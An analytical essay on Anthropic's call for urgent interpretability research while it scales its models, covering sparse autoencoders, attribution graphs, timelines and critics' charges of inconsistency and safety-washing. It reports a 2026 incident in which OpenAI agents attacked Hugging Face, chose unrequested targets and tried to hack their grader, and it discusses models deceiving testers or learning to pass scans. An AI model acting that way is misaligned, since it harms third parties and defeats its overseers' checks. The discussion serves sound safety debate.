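# Frontier AI developers who call interpretability urgent while racing: the criticisms and the replies

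## The 2025 essay that called interpretability urgent

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. The field exists because nobody writes a modern AI model line by line. Engineers choose an architecture, data and a training procedure, and training then sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that produce the model's behaviour. Nobody can yet explain in detail how the weights do this, and researchers call this opacity.

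Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. At least one, Anthropic, says publicly that the opacity of these models is dangerous and that interpretability research must speed up, while it continues to build more capable models. Some critics say that the company contradicts itself, others that the research makes it look safer than it is, and others that its warnings are an attempt to get laws that suit it.

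The central text is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It argues that people have to learn to interpret AI models before those models become overwhelmingly powerful. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025), a news report from the day after the essay appeared, dates it to 24 April 2025. Amodei's host at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) told an audience that he had been a senior research scientist at Google Brain and then vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to VentureBeat, seven OpenAI employees left over concerns about AI safety and founded Anthropic in 2021.

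### From opaque numbers to features and circuits

Amodei contrasts language models with ordinary software, in which a feature such as tipping a driver in a food delivery app exists because somebody programmed it. When a model summarises a financial document, its makers cannot say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake on something it usually gets right. He cites Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who likes to say that people grow these systems more than they build them. Developers set the conditions for that growth, as a gardener does with water and light, but do not choose the exact structure that results.

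Olah was among the first to try to explain systematically what had grown inside neural networks, first at Google, then at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. This work became mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model into understandable parts. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers in the field worked mostly on image models, with some success. They found single neurons (a model's small computing units) that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and they could trace how the car neurons used signals from wheel neurons responding to the lower part of the image.

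Language models were harder to interpret. A few neurons stood for a single word or idea, but most responded to a mix of unrelated ones. Anthropic's researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a model holds more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons in overlapping patterns.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling the overlapping patterns apart. It is a small second network, and researchers train it on the internal activity of the first. Take the activity at one layer of the model, at one moment, as a list of numbers x. The SAE tries to rebuild that list as a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

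x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Each d is one pattern, which researchers call a feature. Each f(x) is the strength of that feature at that moment, never below zero; b is a constant, and F is the number of features on offer. Training pushes down the sum of two quantities:

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (total strength of the active features)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. Because of this penalty, the best solution uses few features at a time, and with luck each one then corresponds to a concept that a person can name.

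*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic was then selling. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activity. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, another to security holes in code, and another to scam emails. The team could also turn features up by hand. Claude 3 Sonnet normally refused to write an email requesting money, but it wrote one when the team forced the scam feature to ten times its highest observed level. Turning up the bridge feature produced "Golden Gate Claude", a version that brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

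Amodei reports this work as the discovery of "over 30 million features", and adds that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. He does not mention that many of the 30 million were never seen to be active. The largest of the three SAEs had places for 33,554,432 features, but Templeton and colleagues counted roughly 65 per cent of those as dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves about 12 million. Some of the dead features may respond to something too rare for the sample to contain, but it is generous to say that they were found when nobody has seen them become active.

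The meaning of the features that do activate is also in question. The reader's notes *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* object to naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly, because most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features captured the model's real computation. They also warned that finding a feature for deception proves little, since a model can know about lies without telling them.

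Even a perfect list of features would not show how the features interact. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) illustrates this with a medical case. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, received a description of a woman who was thirty weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea. It proposed asking next about visual disturbances. It could have reached that answer by a superficial association of words or by something closer to understanding. To tell which, an investigator needs to know which features activate which others. A group of connected features that carries out a step of the computation is called a circuit.

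Amodei illustrates a circuit with the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) had reported this experiment a month before his essay, again on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered "Austin", but it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the team built a stand-in for the model that replaced its neurons with 30 million features, many of them nameable. They used the stand-in to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how strongly one feature drives another. In the graph, Dallas features drove Texas features, which together with "capital" features drove the output "Austin".

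The researchers then tested the diagram on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, taken from a parallel prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the middle step is real, though the model also uses a shortcut that skips it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and inspect, so the finding doesn't rest on Anthropic's word.

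The Dallas example is a success picked from a mixed record. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and they thought that even those graphs showed only a small fraction of what was going on in the model. Amodei concedes that researchers, working by hand, have found only a small number of the millions of circuits he expects to exist.

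### The argument for hurrying

Amodei opens with a premise about AI progress as a whole: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He holds that the forces behind the technology are too strong for anyone to halt, but that people can still influence the order in which things happen. He wants interpretability to come before very powerful AI. Much depends on this premise, but he spends little time defending it.

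He then attributes a range of dangers to opacity. A model might act in harmful ways that its makers never intended, and they cannot predict or rule out such behaviour without seeing what produces it. A malicious user might trick a model into helping with a biological or cyber weapon. Developers can discover such tricks ("jailbreaks") only by chance, one at a time, but if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block the whole class. Opacity also prevents banks from using these models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation.

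Deception is the essay's strongest argument for interpretability, because ordinary testing cannot settle whether a model is deceptive. Developers test models by talking to them, but a model that deceives people would also deceive its testers. Amodei compares this to asking a man whether he is a terrorist. How he answers may reveal something, but nobody would rely on it. Amodei acknowledges that the evidence for deception is also limited. Experiments had shown models lying under somewhat artificial training, and he knew of some real behaviour that looked like cheating on tests. As of April 2025, he knew of no solid evidence that a model had developed a general intent to deceive in order to gain power. Without a way to catch a model in the act, he writes, the debate depends on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others find laughable, and he sympathises with both.

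He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan of a finished model that would have a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and much else. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor rescans a patient during treatment. He adds in a footnote that the scan is worth having only as an independent check. Developers should therefore be very hesitant to train a model on its results, because the training might teach the model to pass the scan.

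Amodei was encouraged by an early exercise at Anthropic in which one team deliberately planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of these used interpretability tools productively. He wrote that, if the field stayed on its spring 2025 trajectory, he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach the level of a reliable MRI within five to ten years.

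He doubts that there is so much time. He thinks AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. That is an early date rather than a central forecast, but if it and his other estimate are both right, such systems will arrive before the tools to scan them. They would be central to the economy and national security and would act with great autonomy, and he calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He therefore sees a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Partial progress helps, in his view, because every advance lets developers diagnose somewhat more. Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The essay does not define "reliably", "most" or "problems", so it will be hard to judge whether Anthropic has met that goal.

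One of the essay's three proposals is more research. Amodei urges academics and independent researchers to join in, and says that many parts of the field don't need huge computing resources. He also appeals to competitors' commercial interests, saying that Anthropic intends to sell interpretability as a "unique advantage" to industries that need explanations, and that rivals who don't want this to happen should invest in it too.

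His second proposal is for governments to pass light disclosure rules that require companies to publish their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. The template for this is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it must have. Disclosure would show which companies behave responsibly and so encourage a "race to the top", Anthropic's name for its strategy of leading commercially so that rivals copy its safety practices. He opposes a law that would make companies scan their models, because he thinks the technique is too immature for anyone to say what the law should require.

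The last proposal is to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. If the United States and its allies held a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to improve interpretability before going further. Without the controls, he expects both sides to reach powerful AI at the same time, which would make a slowdown impossible. He is nearly as pessimistic about slowing down companies within democracies, which he compares to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thinks compelling evidence of danger might slow them, and that interpretability is the likeliest source of such evidence. Apart from chip controls, then, the best hope of gaining time for interpretability research depends on what that research finds.

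Amodei is committed to the essay's argument, and so is Anthropic through the 2027 goal. He credits Google DeepMind and OpenAI with "some interpretability efforts" and encourages them to put in more resources, but he is trying to persuade them, not speaking for them. A critic who wants to hold Google DeepMind or OpenAI to the warning that the world is running out of time to understand AI needs a statement from that company, because employing an interpretability team is not the same as making that claim.

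### What Anthropic was selling at the time

Anthropic was a fast-growing business when the essay came out. Two months earlier it had launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* called "our most intelligent model to date", at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It also released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that can take on substantial engineering work for programmers. Anthropic's customers included Zoom, Pfizer and Snowflake. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025) reported that the company closed a $3.5 billion funding round on 3 March at a valuation of $61.5 billion, on top of $8 billion from Amazon and a recent $1 billion from Google. Anthropic said it would spend the money on next-generation systems, more computing capacity, expansion abroad, and deeper research in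 mechanistic interpretability and alignment (making models pursue what their makers intend).

The Decoder reported that Anthropic was aiming for revenue of up to $34.5 billion by 2027, the year of the interpretability goal, compared with a projected $3.7 billion in 2025. Anthropic (2025) put its run-rate revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion by August. Four weeks after the essay, the company released its next generation of models, including Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) called the best coding model in the world. Anthropic (2026) reported that by May 2026 its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion and investors valued the company at $965 billion.

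Some money did go to interpretability. In April 2025 Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, a start-up that works on interpretability, and in Goodfire's announcement Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI's 'Internal Thoughts'* cited a report that this was Anthropic's first investment in another start-up. The investment fits the essay's recommendations to companies, though the full $50 million from all investors is much smaller than the sums above.

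### What each charge would have to show

Critics of companies that warn about AI while selling it often treat several complaints as one. Each complaint needs different evidence, and a company could be guilty of one but not the others.

A company is inconsistent if its conduct doesn't fit its stated beliefs. To show that Anthropic is inconsistent, a critic has to show that its model-building shortens the time available for interpretability, and that nothing else the company believes reconciles this with calling interpretability urgent. The second part is harder, because Amodei offers a reconciling belief in his first paragraph, that nobody can stop AI development. If that is true, one company's withdrawal would change little, and the company may do more good by staying and helping to steer. The critic must therefore dispute that premise or argue that Anthropic is speeding up development. Evidence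 that Amodei is sincere would not answer the charge, because sincere people can hold beliefs that clash with what they do.

Safety-washing means presenting work as contributing more to safety than it does. To support the charge, a critic has to compare what the company tells the public about its interpretability research with what the research can do and whether it has ever changed a decision about a model. The charge can hold even if the researchers are honest and able, if their work functions mainly as reassurance. When Anthropic (2025) announced its next funding round, it listed "pioneering alignment and interpretability work" among the things that underpin its models' performance and reliability. Such commercial usefulness does not prove safety-washing, because research can help sell a product and also make it safer. If the tools worked very well, the charge of safety-washing would fail,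 but the charge of inconsistency would be unaffected.

Regulatory positioning is the use of warnings about risk to win rules that suit the company giving the warning. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of this in November 2025, after it had raised the alarm over a cyberattack carried out with AI. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he wrote to a US senator, as Fortune (2025) reported. He thought the warning was meant to push legislators into restricting open-source models. LeCun was responding to a different warning from the one in the essay, but to support the charge in either case, a critic has to identify particular rules, show that they would favour Anthropic over its rivals, and connect the warnings to the effort to get them. In the essay, the candidate rules are a disclosure duty modelled on a policy Anthropic already had and chip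 controls that would hold back Chinese competitors. A critic who claims that Anthropic issues its warnings to win such rules also needs evidence of intent. Whether the warnings are true does not settle that question, because people can be honestly wrong about a danger or exploit a real one.

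## The charge of inconsistency between warning and scaling

If people must understand AI models before those models become very powerful, a developer can help in two ways. It can speed up the research or slow down the models, and a year gained either way is worth about the same. Amodei gives nearly all of his April 2025 essay to the first, while Anthropic trains and sells models that bring the deadline closer. Critics object to the combination, and their argument has five steps:

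1. It would be unacceptable for very powerful models to arrive while nobody understands how they work.
2. At current speeds, the models may well arrive before the understanding does.
3. Slower progress in models would leave more time for the research.
4. Anthropic makes progress in models faster.
5. Anthropic is therefore worsening a situation that it calls unacceptable.

Amodei himself asserts the first three steps. He writes that even a one- or two-year lead, partly spent on interpretability, could decide whether the "MRI for AI" works when it is needed. He came close to conceding the fourth in November 2026. Even so, the fifth step does not amount to inconsistency. People reasonably do things that worsen a problem when they expect the alternatives to worsen it more, and the dispute is about whether Anthropic has such a reason.

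Some critics add that interpretability research itself speeds up the race, because a company that understands its models better may also learn how to make them more capable. Amodei doesn't discuss this, though he says Anthropic will look for a commercial advantage in interpretability. Nobody in the early discussion of the essay estimated the size of the effect, so this argument adds little to the charge for now.

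### The timetable in the 2025 essay

Amodei's dates support the second step. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, which means by some date between April 2030 and April 2035. He thought that powerful AI could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. The shortest gap between the two forecasts runs from the end of 2027 to April 2030, about 2.3 years, and the longest runs from the start of 2026 to April 2035, about 9.3 years. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic also gave an outer limit for powerful AI, "almost certainly no later than 2030", which supplies the last row here:

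| Powerful AI arrives | Reliable scan in April 2030 | Reliable scan in April 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 4.3 years late | 9.3 years late |
| End of 2027 | 2.3 years late | 7.3 years late |
| End of 2030 | 0.7 years early | 4.3 years late |

The scan comes first only if the models take as long as Anthropic thought they plausibly could and the research takes five years.

Export controls don't close the gap. If democracies used all of the two-year lead that Amodei hoped the controls might give them, the shortest gap would still be about four months. If they used all of a one-year lead, the longest gap would be 8.3 years. By late 2026 the lead looked smaller than he had hoped. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report on his November 2026 essay, reports his estimate that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

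These dates are less firm than they look in the table. "As soon as" marks an early date, and "within" leaves room for success before 2030. Partial progress also counts, since even an unreliable tool might catch a dangerous flaw in 2027. A defender of Anthropic can use all three points to argue that the gap is smaller. But Amodei uses the early date to show that interpretability is urgent, so if powerful AI is more likely to arrive in 2033, interpretability is also somewhat less urgent.

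Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 would also help, if the company met it. But 2027 was a goal rather than a forecast, and the earliest date Amodei would bet on strongly was more than two years later. On that timeline, faster research alone would probably not be enough, so his plan also needed a way to gain time.

### Footnote 11 and the evidence for slowing down

In the essay's eleventh footnote, Amodei doubts that the extra time will come, because AI is so valuable. He writes that compelling evidence of danger, most likely from interpretability, would make a slowdown "just barely possible".

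This looks circular. Interpretability researchers need time, which they will get only if companies slow down. Companies will slow down only if they are shown evidence, and interpretability researchers are the most likely to find it.

Amodei's argument contains a dependency, but it isn't circular in the logician's sense, because he doesn't assume what he is trying to prove. Whether the dependency is a problem for him turns on how much interpretability it would take to find a "smoking gun". Researchers need only one clear case to show that a model is plotting against its makers, but they need something like the full scan to show that a model isn't. That one case could come years before the full scan, so early tools might give researchers time to build mature ones. He also calls interpretability only the most likely source of such evidence, which leaves others open.

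The weakness is that development continues when the early tools find nothing, which could mean either that the model is harmless or that it is dangerous in a way the tools cannot detect.

Anthropic had seen part of this problem by 2023, when one of its employees answered online questions about the company's published views on safety. The employee wrote that staff opinion as a whole was spread fairly evenly across the range from alignment being easy to it being nearly impossible. If the pessimistic view was right, the employee said, the first task was to recognise it, which would be very hard. Mechanistic interpretability was meant for this case. The employee called it "a high-risk, high-reward bet" that might well not succeed in time but could show whether the pessimistic view was true and, if so, give the world compelling evidence of it.

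So the dependency in footnote 11 was a deliberate plan that its makers knew was risky. But the same employee wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence *against* the pessimistic view. That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build. In footnote 11 the burden has moved to those who see danger, because companies will keep building until somebody produces compelling evidence of it. Amodei is predicting how companies will behave, while the employee was saying how they should, and both could be right. If so, Amodei expects his industry to break a rule that one of his staff had set out.

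A critic replied to the employee at the time that a company that expects its larger models to surprise it should stop enlarging them. It could first work out how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and show that it could predict the next ones. The critic also complained that Anthropic found a reason to scale in every scenario. If alignment was easy, scaling was fine, and if it was nearly impossible, Anthropic had to scale to sound the alarm. This is a fair objection to the 2023 plan, in which Anthropic did not say in advance what finding would make it stop.

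### The dispute over "propaganda"

Within days of the April 2025 essay's publication, a critic in an online discussion wrote that it contained propaganda by its second sentence and that they had stopped reading. The critic was objecting to the passage in which Amodei calls AI progress "inexorable" and compares it to a bus that nobody can stop.

The critic used "propaganda" to mean a message that people spread because it is useful to them, whether or not it is true. One example was wartime recruiting posters, which a government prints to win the war and which look much the same if the war is unjust. The critic drew a closer comparison with a president who starts a war and then remarks that war is inevitable. The critic argued that the belief that nobody can stop AI is very convenient for Amodei, because it lets him make a great deal of money without being a monster, and that he presents it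 as a lesson of experience without arguing for it. The critic added that Anthropic's senior staff rarely defend in public their decision to speed up a technology that, by the critic's account, they think has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction or something as bad.

Another participant asked whether this meant that Amodei was lying. This person objected that the word "propaganda" conflated three accusations: that a statement is false, that it benefits the speaker, and that it lacks evidence. Plenty of people have argued elsewhere that nobody can stop AI, and Amodei may simply believe them. After the critic described the wider pattern of silence, the objector accepted that such a pattern would justify the word.

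Even if Amodei is sincere, his essay barely defends its premise that a slowdown is unlikely. He briefly cites the economic value of AI, in footnote 11, and the rivalry with China, which he thinks would make any slowdown essentially impossible if the US and China reached powerful AI at the same time.

Two other readers were more sympathetic to the essay. They read the "security buffer", Amodei's name for time gained through a lead over China, as a conditional pause. Developers would build up a lead, slow down or stop near the dangerous point, and put their effort into safety. One of the two thought this was arguably the most useful idea in the essay. On this reading, Amodei opposed only slowing down now, and building now creates the lead. That removes much of the inconsistency, although the lead he describes belongs to the United States and its allies and comes from chip controls. Somebody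 in those countries has to build the models, but he doesn't show that it has to be Anthropic.

### Sam Altman's answer in 2024

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, faced the same question a year before the essay. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed him at a summit in Geneva on 30 May 2024, just after OpenAI announced that it was training its next model. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman said that OpenAI had "certainly" not solved interpretability, and Thompson asked whether that was an argument against releasing new, more powerful models. A news report, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works*, gives the question in the same words.

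Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, but people know he can follow rules, and they can ask him to explain his thinking. He said there were other ways to understand an AI system, and that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized". In the same month he told Harvard Magazine (2024) that fully understanding how ChatGPT produces its outputs might not be a feasible goal.

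This answer avoids inconsistency by rejecting the first step of the argument. If knowing a model's behaviour well is enough, a company can release models it cannot interpret without contradicting itself. But Altman then has to rely on behaviour, which Amodei says cannot expose a model that is good at deceiving. The comparison with a human brain is also weak, and Altman undermined it later in the interview when he warned against assuming that AI systems think like humans and said that he tries to see each one as "an alien intelligence". People can trust a stranger's explanations to some degree because they have long experience of other humans, but they have no such experience of alien intelligences.

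### The reply that somebody else will build it

Amodei's defence is that nobody can stop powerful AI, and that authoritarian states would build it first if democracies held back. He kept to this position after the 2025 essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January 2026 essay, which describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that essay was good in many ways, but complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei essentially reaffirmed his commitment to racing on the ground that others would go ahead regardless. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that in June Amodei described international cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls against autocracies.

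*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, which is critical of the company, reconstructs its strategy in a way that fits these statements. In this account, Anthropic stays at the frontier so that it has a say when governments make policy. It races to build roughly human-level AI that can help with safety research, and it encourages the West to race too. Someone who holds the beliefs behind this strategy can call interpretability urgent and keep scaling without contradiction.

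One difficulty for the defence is that critics of Anthropic need only show that someone can slow AI development, not that someone can stop it. But the closeness of the race helps the company. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei as saying that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were in the lead and closed tomorrow, its rivals would reach the same point within months, so the time gained directly would be a small part of even the shortest gap in the timetable. Closing might gain more time indirectly, because rivals with less competition might hurry less, but nobody has measured that.

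Each company can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, but each is also one of the others that the rest point to. So even if this excuses any one company, it can't excuse the industry as a whole. That is an argument for collective rules, which Amodei eventually called for.

Some people reject the premise that AI progress is "inexorable". Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what the market rewards. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. There is disagreement inside Anthropic too. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which an employee wrote in a personal capacity, is fairly pessimistic about restraint, especially between countries, but is much less certain than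 "inexorable" implies. It does not dismiss the possibility of extraordinary national and international efforts, since political will could change dramatically and there are many precedents for effort on that scale.

### The turn to pacing in 2026

Amodei changed his position in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). Under this approach, which he calls pacing, companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

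Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

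The change fits footnote 11 better than it first seems. Amodei had written that compelling evidence might make a slowdown barely possible, and he now thought he had some. But he was wrong that interpretability was the most likely source. In his account of the incident, the evidence is what the agents did, and he cites no features or circuits. This removes the apparent circularity, since the case for slowing down did not have to wait for interpretability. It also weakens one of his 2025 arguments for interpretability research, that it was the best hope of persuading people to slow down.

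Amodei now believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. His 2025 forecast put the reliable scan between 3.6 and 8.6 years away, so a year or two would not be enough. But he no longer relied on the scan alone. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to improve operations, alignment and testing as well as interpretability.

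He also explains why he had not asked for this earlier. He writes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is plausible for deception and for misbehaviour by agents, which those models could hardly manage, but it is less convincing for interpretability. Researchers had found circuits in image models before 2020, and Anthropic's main results came from Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, neither of which was close to the powerful AI he feared. He had also said in 2025 that he would use an extra year or two to finish the MRI.

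Other executives quickly agreed with him. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that Altman had already said in the summer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He said this on the day more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers called for the tools to make pacing possible. After the September essay he endorsed pacing outright, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Endorsing pacing is easy, but these endorsements count against Amodei's picture of companies that nobody could persuade to slow down. Governments were the greater obstacle. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

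The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* also points out a tension in Amodei's proposal, which asks the United States to slow down and to widen its lead over China at the same time. The article cites a mathematical model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, this outcome disappears if the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its supply of chips is cut. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that convincing China of the danger might protect an American slowdown better than chip controls would.

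### What Amodei conceded in November

Two months later, in the sequel *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation and nearly conceded the fourth step of the critics' argument. He wrote that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He called this a real tension, admitted that Anthropic had made mistakes in handling it, and argued that its record supports the strategy overall. In his 2025 metaphor, people could only steer the bus, but now he wanted them to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

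He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He added, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

Calling a pause "infeasible" is a different objection from calling it "undesirable". If Amodei thinks a pause is merely infeasible, he might welcome one that everybody joined, and his disagreement with his critics is about politics. If he thinks it is undesirable, he would reject even a pause that China observed, and inevitability was never his main reason for building. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, asked him to say which he believes. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if all the relevant parties took part, and thinks that in that case he should defend his opposition on the other two grounds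 alone.

Mowshowitz further objected that by trying to lead, Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence. He thinks the best practices on offer are still badly inadequate, and if so, they don't justify the race to superintelligence. Amodei himself admits that a company can set an example without being in first place. Mowshowitz also found no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or of why he expects to notice and stop if he is wrong.

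The last objection relates to Amodei's argument in the 2025 essay that talking to a model cannot show whether it is deceiving its makers. If he is right, a company's promise to stop when it believes its models are unsafe is only as reliable as its other means of finding out. The Hugging Face incident proves that some warnings are visible from outside, but the agents in that case were not hiding well. If a model hid its intentions, the promise would depend on interpretability tools that, by Amodei's own forecast, might not be ready until the 2030s.

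Others thought the turn came too late or did not go far enough. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants a law banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control. These critics now accuse Amodei of proposing too small a remedy for the danger he describes, rather than of refusing to slow down. This dispute is about degree, so it is much harder to settle by pointing to a contradiction.

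### Whether inconsistency would refute the warning

Interpretability could be just as urgent even if the critics are entirely right that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warning. The case for urgency rests on the claims that nobody can read the workings of AI models in detail, that behavioural tests can miss a model that is good at deceiving, and that capabilities are growing faster than understanding. Whether these claims are true doesn't depend on what Anthropic sells. Many of the critics rely on them too, since a company can be blamed for shortening the time left for interpretability only if that time matters.

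Conduct bears on the claims that people accept on Amodei's word. Outsiders can check some of the research, as Arora and colleagues did when they found circuitry like that of the Dallas example in an open-weight model. They can't do the same for the claims that progress is inexorable, that a reliable scan is five to ten years off, or that Anthropic would stop if it had to. Amodei has a large financial interest in people believing the first and last of these claims, so it is reasonable to give his word less weight there. It is harder to say which way to correct his forecasts of powerful AI, because an early date can encourage customers to think his company's models are powerful, which helps sales, but also encourage the public to think they are dangerous, which hurts the company.

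## The charge of safety-washing

A developer could answer the charge of inconsistency and still mislead people about how much its research improves safety. The term "safety-washing" comes from greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental good deeds to distract from the damage it does. Critics of Anthropic's interpretability work use the word for three complaints. Some think the company oversells its results. Some think a famous safety team makes the whole company look responsible, so that people tolerate its scaling and worried researchers join it instead of opposing it. Others think interpretability is largely product development, which Anthropic calls safety work because that sounds better.

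If Anthropic described every result modestly, nobody could accuse it of overselling, but it would also look more responsible, so modesty may not help against the charge of safety-washing.

### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, who had written several papers on interpretability himself, made the most detailed case that Anthropic oversells its work in the field. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions, each with a probability, about what the company's next SAE paper would contain. Templeton and colleagues published that paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, on 21 May, and Casper checked his predictions against it the same day. In *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024), he called the experiments brilliant but said the paper had underperformed his expectations.

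The full wording of the predictions survives in Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on a site where people bet play money on future events. In plainer language they were:

| What the paper would contain | Casper's probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| People look at the text that activates a feature and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
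| Researchers pick features that look clear and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Retraining the model through its SAE features, with better results than standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
| A model with an SAE inserted loses abilities that the SAE's training data didn't cover | 20% | No |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did cover | 25% | No |
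| Finding and fixing a new fault that the data did not cover | 5% | No |
| Using an SAE to flag unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Toughening the model by training it against disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits to the model, not ones chosen because a convenient feature existed | 5% | No |

Casper scored the paper with a simple rule. If it did something to which he had given probability p, it gained 1 − p points, and if it didn't, it lost p points. Added up, that is the number of things the paper did minus the number he expected on average:

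3 − 3.74 = −0.74

This is a weak basis for saying that the paper underperformed, because Anthropic did roughly what he had predicted. He had thought each of the seven missing items unlikely. If the items were independent, his probabilities implied about a one in three chance that none of the seven would appear, and the actual result was the single most likely one.

The content of the list matters more than the score. Casper had said beforehand that other researchers had already done things like the first three, and that none of the three would show that SAEs were useful "in a way that is competitive with other techniques". Two of the seven misses, the efficient retraining and the lost abilities, wouldn't count as interpretability even by his account. The paper also had none of the other five, which would have shown an SAE doing something a safety engineer needs.

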